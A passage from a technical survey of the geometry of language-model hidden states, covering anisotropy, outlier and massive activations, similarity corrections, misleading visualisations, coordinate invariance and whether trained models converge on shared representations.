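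The last row of the table shows why researchers can't sample the whole space evenly. V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens. One state per token would be enough to put a point in every region of a space with at most about 45 coordinates. Researchers can study the places where real prompts land, but nearly all of activation space will never contain a computed state.

These figures depend on the coordinates being independent. If the coordinates vary together, the points behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and distances concentrate less. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that Euclidean distances between unembedding vectors did not concentrate in three of five language models. Those models still had hubs, which are vectors among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. The paper also proves that distances based on a model's next-token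 probabilities need not concentrate.

### States that share a direction

If states pointed in random directions, the cosine between two unrelated ones would be near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for a width of 768. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in each layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

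Researchers call this anisotropy and often say that the states occupy a narrow cone. When the average cosine between pairs of states is 0.6, the states lie at about 39° to their common direction. That would be a wide cone in three dimensions, but in 768 dimensions it contains less than $10^{-150}$ of all directions.

A shared offset is enough to produce such a cone. Suppose each state is a fixed vector $m$ plus a random part $r$ that points in a different direction each time. The average cosine is then roughly

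$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2}$$

so a value of 0.6 means that the fixed part accounts for 60% of the squared length. The random parts can still be as varied as before.

Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine for random pairs of words from the other cosines. For example, if occurrences of one word have an average cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the occurrences are less alike than random words. After this adjustment, vectors for the same word in different contexts showed almost no similarity in GPT-2's last layer, and Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers make vectors highly specific to their context. A closer look at the coordinates contradicted this conclusion.

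### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can measure how much each coordinate contributes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$ over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The averages for all 768 coordinates add up to the model's average cosine.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Shares of the three largest coordinates |
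|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5%, 26.9%, 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3%, 13.1%, 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3%, 26.2%, 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6%, 0.1%, 0.0% |

In the word vectors of word2vec and GloVe, the average cosine was only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth of that average. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest coordinates from the transformers' vectors, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer. Occurrences of the same word then clearly resembled each other in every layer, contrary to Ethayarajh's result.

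They infer that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates and not a global property of the space. Part of this is true of any anisotropic set. For vectors scaled to length one, the average cosine between random pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector, which always lies along a single direction. Their actual finding is that this direction lies almost entirely along one to three coordinate axes. Rotating the space would leave every cosine unchanged but spread the effect over all 768 coordinates, and breaking the average cosine down by coordinate would then show nothing unusual.

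A coordinate with a large constant value raises all cosines together and leaves their order almost intact. A coordinate that varies widely does more harm because it determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by correlating the cosines before and after removing the largest coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, the cosines without the top three coordinates explained 23% of the variance in the original ones. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines explained only 5% after a single coordinate was removed.

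A few coordinates can also dominate Euclidean distance. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variance in the full distances. The published Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are less useful because they match the cosine figures to three decimal places in every layer, which looks like a copying error.

The coordinates that dominate the cosine matter much less to the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the KL divergence from the original next-token distribution. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing a dominant coordinate barely changed the distribution. This is an extreme case of the unevenness that the Fisher metric describes.

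Newer models don't all follow this pattern. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models and found between 4 and 38 coordinates in each that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 of them among its 5,120 coordinates, and setting them to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model. With only the 36 kept, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens over 50,000 passages, most often "the". These coordinates apparently raise the scores of common words, and the other coordinates have to offset this when a rarer word fits better. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B were exceptions, losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy without theirs.

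### Massive activations

Some values are far larger still but occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number in a state that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations in this model appeared in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token of a text and at its first full stop or line break.

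The values appear abruptly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. Setting the four largest to zero at layer 2 made the model useless, raising its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their average values had no effect, so the model needs them as constants, and they contain almost no information about the text. *Massive Activations* also found that the model's attention concentrates on the tokens where they occur. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) later showed that removing them isn't always disastrous.

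These large values push the cosine between two states close to 1. Suppose two states of LLaMA2-7B both have the values 2,622 and $-1,547$ in the two special coordinates, and the other 4,094 coordinates are random numbers of about 0.5 in size. The special pair has a length of 3,044 and the rest a length of 32, so the cosine is about 0.9999 regardless of the text. Most prefixes don't end at a token with such large values, so their states aren't affected. But a random sample of tokens usually contains some that are, and Timkey and van Schijndel had already noticed that any two first tokens in the middle layers of GPT-2 have a cosine above 0.99.

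Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise in Llama and Qwen models. For the affected coordinates, an early feed-forward network computes something close to

$$\lambda\,\langle s, \tilde h\rangle^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and $\lambda$ a very large number. Only an input that lies along $s$ sets off the spike. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text and turns it towards $s$. More than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike in first position. Near the top of the stack, other layers add values of the opposite sign and cancel the spikes, which is why final states don't have them.

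Researchers still dispute the details. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the values emerge within one layer, and that they then keep a stable direction and make states less diverse. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that one earlier explanation works for only a few models, and that a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input acts as the switch.

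### Whether self-attention causes anisotropy

An early explanation was based on how rare tokens are trained. Whenever a token is not the next one, the loss pushes its unembedding vector away from the current hidden state. Rare tokens get almost no other push, so their unembedding vectors all drift in the same direction. In models that use the same table for embedding and unembedding, their embeddings drift too.

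Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare words explain anisotropy by examining models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare words in their vocabulary. These models were also anisotropic, some even more so. Most speech transformers and several image transformers were anisotropic as well, but most convolutional image models, which have no attention, were not.

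They trace the effect to sharp attention, in which a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens. Sharp weights require large inner products between queries and keys. When they added the same vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer block, the attention weights became sharper. Across BERT's training checkpoints, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line, in the same or opposite directions, as attention sharpened.

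The experiments show that anisotropy and sharp attention develop together, and that rare tokens can't be the only cause. They don't show that anisotropy is "inherent" to attention, since two of the image transformers had little of it. Anisotropy doesn't require attention either. *Lost in State Space* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.9999 in Mamba-130M, which has no attention, although it took the vectors from the model's recurrent memory, not its residual stream.

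The design of the normalisation steps also matters, at least for the most extreme values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying one component at a time. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818. Three other forms of normalisation reduced it to between 92 and 520 without raising perplexity (9.8 to 10.0, compared with 10.1). Massive activations are therefore avoidable, but the experiment didn't track the average cosine, so the shared direction may well remain without them.

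In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that training updates concentrate more along the directions in which the states already vary most than along an equal number of random directions. That would make an uneven cloud of states more uneven over time, but they did not test this with an intervention.

Researchers no longer agree that anisotropy is a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that spreading vectors perfectly evenly in all directions can be incompatible with clusters, and that increasing anisotropy during training sometimes helps. Anisotropy also varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embedding tables of six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the model ranked second.

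Part of the dispute is about measurement, because average cosine does not reliably show whether a cloud of points varies equally in every direction. It is high for a round cloud far from the origin and zero for a needle-shaped cloud centred on the origin. William Rudman and colleagues therefore proposed IsoScore in 2022, which is 1 when the variance is equal in all dimensions and falls as it becomes uneven. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both average cosine and IsoScore for that reason.

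### What the corrections assume

By 2026, careful studies check whether raw cosines are reliable before interpreting them. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) first computes two figures for each layer, the average cosine of random pairs and the length of the mean vector divided by the vectors' mean length. If all vectors have equal length, the first figure is the square of the second. How to correct the similarities is less settled. Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs.

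Centring subtracts the mean of a sample from every state. The states $(30, 1, 1)$ and $(30, -1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.996, but if the mean is $(30, 0, 0)$, their cosine after centring is $-1$. Euclidean distances don't change. Centring relies on a representative sample, and a mean from Wikipedia may be wrong for code. It also doesn't correct for coordinates that vary widely, which is why it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

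Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It worked best overall, improving results everywhere except in BERT's early layers, and the last layers then matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Standardising treats every coordinate as equally important. That may improve the match with human ratings of word pairs, but the 36 coordinates in Pythia-12B affect its predictions far more than 36 others do.

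Massive activations cause a further problem by inflating a coordinate's standard deviation. If one token in 128 has a value near 2,557 in some coordinate and the rest have values around zero, the standard deviation is about 225. Dividing by it shrinks a typical difference of 0.5 between ordinary tokens to 0.002, so the coordinate contributes almost nothing to the comparison. Leaving first tokens out of the sample avoids this.

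A third method, all-but-the-top, centres the states and then removes the few directions along which they vary most, on the assumption that those directions contain nothing of interest. Its results depended heavily on how many directions were removed, and they were poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

Rank correlation replaces each number in a state with its rank among the state's coordinates, so a value of 2,622 counts only as the largest of 4,096. It needs no sample, and it improved results at every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. But it gives the same weight to the step from the 2,000th to the 2,001st value, which may be noise, as to the step from the second largest to the largest.

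Standardising and ranking both depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the space would change their results. None of the four corrections accounts for how the model uses a state. Comparing the next-token distributions directly is a safer way to tell whether two final states lead to similar predictions.

### What two-dimensional pictures invent and hide

Plots of states on a page have to discard nearly all the dimensions, and the three common methods go wrong in different ways.

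Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which the points vary most, and a plot usually shows the first two. Suppose someone applies it to middle-layer states of LLaMA2-7B from 128-token texts, including the first token of each. If ordinary coordinates vary by about 0.5, the first axis accounts for about 98% of the variance and only separates the first tokens from the rest, which appear so close together that they look like a single dot.

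PCA can also produce a curve from noise. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 that a long random walk with independent steps in many dimensions has about 61% of its variance on the first axis and 15% on the second, and that its path plotted on those two axes is a smooth parabola. Like a random walk, a state's path through the layers is a running sum, so a smooth arc in such a plot is weak evidence of anything the model learned.

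t-SNE works with neighbours. It converts the distances from each point into probabilities of being its neighbour, and arranges the points on the page so that similar probabilities result. It adjusts the scale around each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. Tight and loose groups therefore come out at similar sizes, and the gaps between groups have little meaning. In 2016 Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson ran it on points from a single normal distribution in 100 dimensions. With the number of neighbours set to 2, the picture showed distinct clusters that did not exist.

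*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* contains a milder case. To explain why some heads attend mostly to the first token, it plots queries and keys with t-SNE and reports that the first token's keys are closer to the queries than other keys are. In other heads, it reports that both kinds of key are about equally far from the queries. But t-SNE does not preserve these distances, and attention depends on inner products, not distances. The explanation may still be right, but the evidence for it would have to come from the inner products.

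UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then draws the resulting network by pulling linked points together and pushing the others apart. It has a reputation for preserving the overall shape of the data better than t-SNE does. Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman found in 2021 that this difference comes largely from the starting layout. When they ran UMAP on points from a slightly noisy circle, it preserved the circle only if it started from a layout computed from the data instead of random positions. A break or a knot in a UMAP plot may therefore come from the starting layout rather than the data, and running UMAP again from a different layout is an easy way to check.

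## Different geometries behind the same predictions

Distances and angles between states depend on the coordinates a model happens to use, and the model's predictions don't determine those coordinates. Take any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $A$, replace every final state $h$ with $Ah$, and replace every unembedding vector $w_t$ with $A^{-\top} w_t$ (the transposed inverse of $A$ times $w_t$). The logits don't change:

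$$\langle A^{-\top} w_t,\, A h\rangle = w_t^{\top} A^{-1} A\, h = \langle w_t, h \rangle$$

Every token therefore keeps its probability after every prefix.

Suppose three prefixes have the final states $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and let $A = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, which multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. In the toy model with the tokens "cup", "pot" and "sink", the unembedding vectors become $(0.25,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.25,-1)$. The second state moves to $(4,0)$, but its logits are still 1, 0 and $-1$.

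| From the first state | To the second | To the third |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the original coordinates | 1 | 2 |
| Distance after stretching | 4 | 2 |
| KL divergence in both cases | 0.31 | 1.04 |

The first state's nearest neighbour changes from the second state to the third, although the predictions stay the same. Here the original distances happen to rank those two states in the same order as the KL divergence does, but training could just as well have produced the stretched version.

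Any such $A$ keeps straight lines straight, parallel lines parallel, and midpoints at the midpoint. A flat boundary that separates two groups of states still separates them. But $A$ can change lengths, angles, nearest neighbours and the axes that PCA finds.

### What a transformer allows exactly

In a model with RMS normalisation and separate embedding and unembedding tables, anyone can stretch the final states along one axis by editing the weights. If they multiply the first of the learned factors $\gamma$ by 4 and divide the first number of every unembedding vector by 4, the model computes the same probabilities as before.

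In lower layers, the normalisation steps restrict which transformations leave the predictions unchanged. Rotations still work, because RMS normalisation divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation preserves. After folding the factors $\gamma$ into the matrices that follow them, one can rotate the entire residual stream by rotating every embedding vector and the output of every layer, and reversing the rotation wherever a layer or the unembedding table reads from the stream. The numbers in the states change, but the distances and angles between states stay the same, and so do the predictions. Saleh Ashkboos and colleagues used such rotations in *QuaRot* (2024) to spread out the dominant coordinates, so that a model can run on four-bit numbers.

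If one coordinate is stretched before normalisation, the next matrix cannot exactly undo the stretch. The vector $(1,1)$ has a root mean square of 1, so normalising it changes nothing. Stretching its first coordinate by 4 gives $(4,1)$, which has a root mean square of 2.92 and normalises to $(1.37, 0.34)$. If the next matrix divides the first coordinate by 4, the result is $(0.34, 0.34)$, which has the right direction but about a third of the right length. An exact correction would have to undo the stretch before the model computes the length, and a standard transformer has no step that does this.

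Picozzi writes that activations can undergo any invertible change of coordinates if later layers compensate. This is true in the sense that some network computes the same probabilities from the transformed activations. But that network may need an extra matrix between two layers, so it may not be a transformer of the same design.

### What equal predictions determine

Two models with equal predictions could in principle differ by more than an invertible matrix. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved in 2021 that they can't, under a condition that Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, restate for language models. Both models have the same vocabulary, the same width $d$ and no constants $b_t$. The diversity condition requires that the final states of one model span all $d$ dimensions, and that the differences $w_t - w_0$ between its unembedding vectors and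 that of some fixed token 0 do so too. If the two models give every token the same probability after every prefix $x$, there is an invertible matrix $M$ with

$$h(x) = M\,\tilde h(x), \qquad w_t - w_0 = M^{-\top}(\tilde w_t - \tilde w_0)$$

for all prefixes and tokens, where the tilde marks the other model.

The proof is short. Equal probabilities imply equal logarithms of their ratios, so

$$\langle w_t - w_0,\, h(x)\rangle = \langle \tilde w_t - \tilde w_0,\, \tilde h(x)\rangle$$

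Choose $d$ tokens whose differences $w_t - w_0$ are linearly independent, and write these differences as the rows of a matrix $L$. Let $\tilde L$ be the matrix for the same tokens in the other model. Then $L\,h(x) = \tilde L\,\tilde h(x)$, so $h(x) = L^{-1}\tilde L\,\tilde h(x)$. The matrix $L^{-1}\tilde L$ doesn't depend on the prefix, and it is invertible because the states $h(x)$ span the whole space.

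With RMS normalisation, equal predictions constrain the geometry further. Before the model multiplies by $\gamma$, all normalised vectors have the same length, so the linear map from one model's vectors to the other's must preserve that length. If the vectors are varied enough, the map must be a rotation or a reflection, and every distance and angle at that point in the network would be the same in both models. This is mainly of theoretical interest, because two separately trained models never predict exactly alike.

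Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different widths. A linear map then relates only the parts of the states that contribute to the inner products. For example, if all the differences between unembedding vectors lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space, the state's coordinate perpendicular to that plane has no effect on the predictions and can depend on the prefix in any way. The part that affects predictions has the same dimension in all models with the same predictions, so a model of width 7,168 that exactly matched one of width 4,096 could use at most 4,096 of its dimensions for predicting.

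They then ask which regularities all these equivalent models share. One example is the observation that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects predictions, this is equivalent to

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid x)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid x)} = \beta\, \ln\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid x)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid x)} \quad \text{for every prefix } x$$

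with some constant $\beta$ other than zero. The equation contains only probabilities, so either all models with those probabilities have the parallel or none do.

The same holds for some linear classifiers. Suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" follows a passage, and a fixed linear map plus a constant vector takes the model's state before the question to its state after it, at least in the directions that separate "yes" from "no". A linear classifier can then read the model's answer from the state before the question. If the directions involved all affect next-token predictions, either all equivalent models have this property or none do.

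These results could explain why researchers find the same linear patterns in many models, but not why the patterns exist. They also don't explain why PCA plots often show parallel differences in the full space, where, under the theory, irrelevant coordinates could obscure them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training favours models with little distortion.

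### When predictions are only nearly equal

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions doesn't guarantee that their representations are close to linearly related. This may limit how useful the theorem is for models with very similar predictions.

A two-dimensional example shows how the construction works. Four tokens have unembedding vectors of length $\rho$, with "cup" pointing north, "pot" east, "sink" south and "bowl" west. Each final state has length 1 and lies close to the direction of one token. A second model swaps the vectors for "pot" and "sink" and moves each state along with its token, keeping the angle between state and token the same. No linear map relates the two arrangements, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and "cup"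 and "sink" are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

For a state 10° east of "cup", both models make "cup" the most likely token, but they differ on whether "pot" or "sink" is second. With $\rho = 3$, the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.26. Raising $\rho$ to 12 without moving the states reduces it to 0.0008, because both models then give "cup" a probability of 0.9999 and the tokens they rank differently have almost no probability.

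Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind. The last column below gives the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map relates two sets of vectors and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Length $\rho$ | KL divergence | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
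| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

If every input in the data has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have unrelated representations. Ordinary text leaves less freedom, because a prefix can have several plausible continuations. Suppose a prefix makes "cup" and "pot" equally likely and everything else unlikely. A model can represent this with a state that points between the directions for "cup" and "pot", but not if those directions are opposite. Such prefixes therefore rule out many rearrangements. They do less to fix the relative positions of tokens that are never plausible after the same prefix, such as a French verb ending and a chemical symbol.

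To see whether this happens in trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and restricted the final vectors to two dimensions. The cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

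But the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.13, so they illustrate a weaker point than the theorem, that equally good models can differ in both their predictions and their representations. The restriction to two dimensions also forces the ten categories into some order around a circle. In thousands of dimensions, trucks could be close to cars, ships and horses at once.

Similarity does follow from closeness under a stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. Its main component compares the log-probabilities that two models $p$ and $q$ give to one token $t$ across inputs $x$:

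$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p(t\mid x)}{\psi_t(p)} - \frac{\ln q(t\mid x)}{\psi_t(q)}\right]}$$

The scale $\psi_t(p)$ is the standard deviation of $\ln p(t\mid x) - \ln p(t_0\mid x)$ over the inputs, where $t_0$ is a fixed reference token. The distance is the largest such value over a set of tokens, or a corresponding value with tokens and inputs swapped if that is larger. Two further terms with very small weights make it a proper metric. An unlikely token counts as much as a likely one, so the compass models stay far apart. At $\rho = 12$, their log-probabilities for "pot" at the state near "cup" differ by 13.9.

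This works because differences in log-probability are the numbers $L\,h(x)$ from the proof above. If two models agree on all of them, linear images of their states agree too. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if the distance between two models is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the width. For a width of 4,096, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00012. Even their two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

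They also trained small networks to classify points in a plane, using 20 random starts for each size, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. As the hidden layers grew from 16 to 256 units, the models' predictions became closer under the new distance, and their representations became more similar. The final vectors always had two dimensions, so this result concerns the effect of larger hidden layers, not of more coordinates in the final vectors. It suggests that larger networks end up with more consistent geometries, though the task was very simple.

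### Whether trained models converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge towards a shared representation as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers typically test it by giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measuring whether items that are close together in one model are also close in the other.

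Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways such comparisons can exaggerate similarity. The first affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Even for unrelated random vectors, CKA is above zero and rises with the ratio of width to number of items, so wider models look more alike. The second arises because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 32 and 24 layers have 768 such pairs, and with more pairs, the best match scores higher by chance.

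Their correction is to shuffle the captions among the images many times and repeat the whole search over layers each time. If $c$ is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

$$\frac{\text{score} - c}{1 - c}$$

or zero if the score is below $c$. They applied this to 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 combinations of 12 language models with 17 vision models. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the capability of the language model was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. The same correlation for the share of common nearest neighbours (out of ten per item) stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

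Rotating a model's representations doesn't change its CKA with another model, but stretching them can. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Simon Kornblith's group defended this choice partly by arguing that rotations don't change the course of gradient descent. Two models can therefore have a low CKA even when their representations differ only by an invertible matrix, and that difference isn't evidence against the representations being equivalent.

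You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since nearest neighbours are both local and independent of exact distances. They added a global measure that also doesn't depend on exact distances. For each model, they build a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects all items with the smallest total length, and count how many links two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rises with capability, and its rank correlation with the overlap of neighbours is 0.968 across the 204 pairs, so models agree about more than small neighbourhoods.

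You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert \ln D_1 - \ln D_2\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are its lengths in the two models, rescaled to a common standard. The smaller $\tau$ is, the more a mismatch counts. With $\tau = 0.1$, a difference of 10% lowers the weight to 0.39.

| Value of $\tau$ | Score kept, shared neighbours | Score kept, shared tree links |
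|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any mismatch, even a small one, lowers the score as $\tau$ shrinks, so the steep fall need not mean a large mismatch. These percentages are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 20% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. Whether 20% is a lot depends on how much the distances themselves vary, and in high-dimensional data the distances to near and far neighbours may differ by little more than that. You and colleagues put more weight on a different result, that scores rise less with model capability as the requirement becomes stricter.

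This agreement is a finding about training, because predictions don't determine nearest neighbours, as the stretched example shows, and the vision models in these tests don't predict tokens at all. It is weak evidence about individual states, though, because Gröger and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a caption. The language models they tested are also old, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families.

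Models with similar states may compute them in different ways. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starts and looked for each attention head's best match in the other runs. They compared the heads' attention weights, which relate tokens to each other and don't depend on the coordinates of the states. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that also keeps the model's weights small, made the heads more consistent between runs than training with plain Adam.

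### Ten models compared through their predictions

Picozzi avoids the problem of coordinates by comparing models through their outputs. For each pair of prefixes $i$ and $j$, a model's next-token distributions have the Fisher–Rao distance

$$d_{ij} = 2\arccos \sum_t \sqrt{p_i(t)\,p_j(t)}$$

which is 0 for equal distributions and $\pi$ for distributions with no token in common. Picozzi computed these distances for 200 beginnings of Wikipedia sentences, which gives 19,900 pairs, and measured the rank correlation between the resulting lists for different models. The comparison only asks whether two models order the same pairs from near to far, so they can have different vocabularies and widths.

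Ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some without attention, had an average agreement of 0.88 when compared by their outputs. When compared by cosine distances between their activations, their agreement was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. Picozzi applied random invertible matrices to the activations, which lowered the activation agreement further but left the output agreement unchanged.

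A shared tokenizer doesn't explain the agreement, since it was 0.91 between models with different tokenizers when Picozzi reduced each prediction to the first byte of the text that follows. Simple word statistics don't explain it either, because at least 98% of it remained after removing what a predictor based on short token sequences could account for. The gap between 0.88 and 0.62 is harder to interpret because a few large coordinates can dominate raw cosines. Some of the gap may come from the measure and not from real differences between the models' states.

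We should also expect high agreement between the outputs of good models. Two models that both predict the same language accurately must have similar next-token distributions, so the distances between those distributions must be similar too. Picozzi confirmed this with small artificial languages. Changing the language changed the output geometry by almost exactly the expected amount, while changing the architecture hardly affected it. The 0.88 agreement therefore reflects how far real models have come in learning the same distribution. It doesn't guarantee that their states are arranged alike, as the compass example shows.

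### Two ways to choose a metric

If Euclidean distance is arbitrary, one can look for a distance that changes together with the coordinates, so that the result stays the same. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed one in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), under the name causal inner product. They require that directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender, be perpendicular. This alone doesn't determine an inner product. They add the assumption that such concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, which leads them to an estimate based on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted equally. The inner product of two differences $u$ and $v$ between unembedding vectors is then $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, and the corresponding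 squared length of a step $\delta$ between final states is

$$\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta = \mathrm{Var}_t\,\langle w_t, \delta\rangle$$

The length of a step is the standard deviation of the changes it makes in the logits. An invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change the logits, so it can't change this length. In the example at the start of this section, the second state is 0.82 from the first and the third is 1.63 from the first, and stretching the space doesn't change either distance.

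The Fisher metric also measures the spread of the logit changes, but it weights each token by its current probability. It has the same invariance, since $G$ becomes $A^{-\top} G A^{-1}$ when $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$. The two metrics give quite different lengths for the step $(0, 0.5)$ in the toy model:

| Starting state | Probability of "cup" | Length under the causal inner product | Length under the Fisher metric |
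|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0.333 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0.867 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| $(8,0)$ | 0.9997 | 0.41 | 0.009 |

The causal inner product gives a step the same length wherever it starts, which makes it convenient for comparing directions across prefixes. But it weights rare word fragments as heavily as "the", and a different tokenizer would change the result. It applies only to the final state and the unembedding vectors. Independent concepts are nearly perpendicular under it, but this is limited support because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

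The Fisher metric applies at every layer, and it has a stronger mathematical justification. Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to an overall scale, it is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information. But it describes only small steps around one state. Getting the distance between two middle-layer states requires finding the shortest path between them, which may run through parts of activation space that no prefix reaches.

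Because some steps have little or no length under the Fisher metric, $G$ is also hard to invert, so Picozzi first adds a multiple of a second matrix, $R$. The results stay the same to within rounding error if $R$ changes along with the coordinates, but they change substantially if $R$ is reset to the identity matrix in each coordinate system. Picozzi's main experiments use the identity matrix in the model's own coordinates, which reintroduces part of the arbitrary Euclidean geometry.

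At the final state, both metrics measure only differences in next-token predictions, so neither would separate the two museum prefixes with different brackets if their next-token distributions were identical.

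## How many dimensions the states fill, and whether they form a smooth surface

Stretching a space along one axis changes distances and can change which points are neighbours, but it can't turn a curve into a surface. The dimension of the set that a model's states occupy is therefore the same in every coordinate system, so it is more likely to be a real property of the model than distances or angles are. It is harder to measure, partly because researchers use the word "dimension" for several different numbers.

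### Width, linear dimension and intrinsic dimension

A state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so its activation space has 4,096 dimensions. The linear dimension of a set of states is the smallest number of perpendicular axes that hold a chosen share of its variance, often 99%. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the states vary locally. These numbers can be far apart, as in the curve

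$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0)$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$ and 4,092 zeros follow the first four entries. Each of those four entries has a quarter of the variance, so the linear dimension is 4. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because $t$ alone determines the position.

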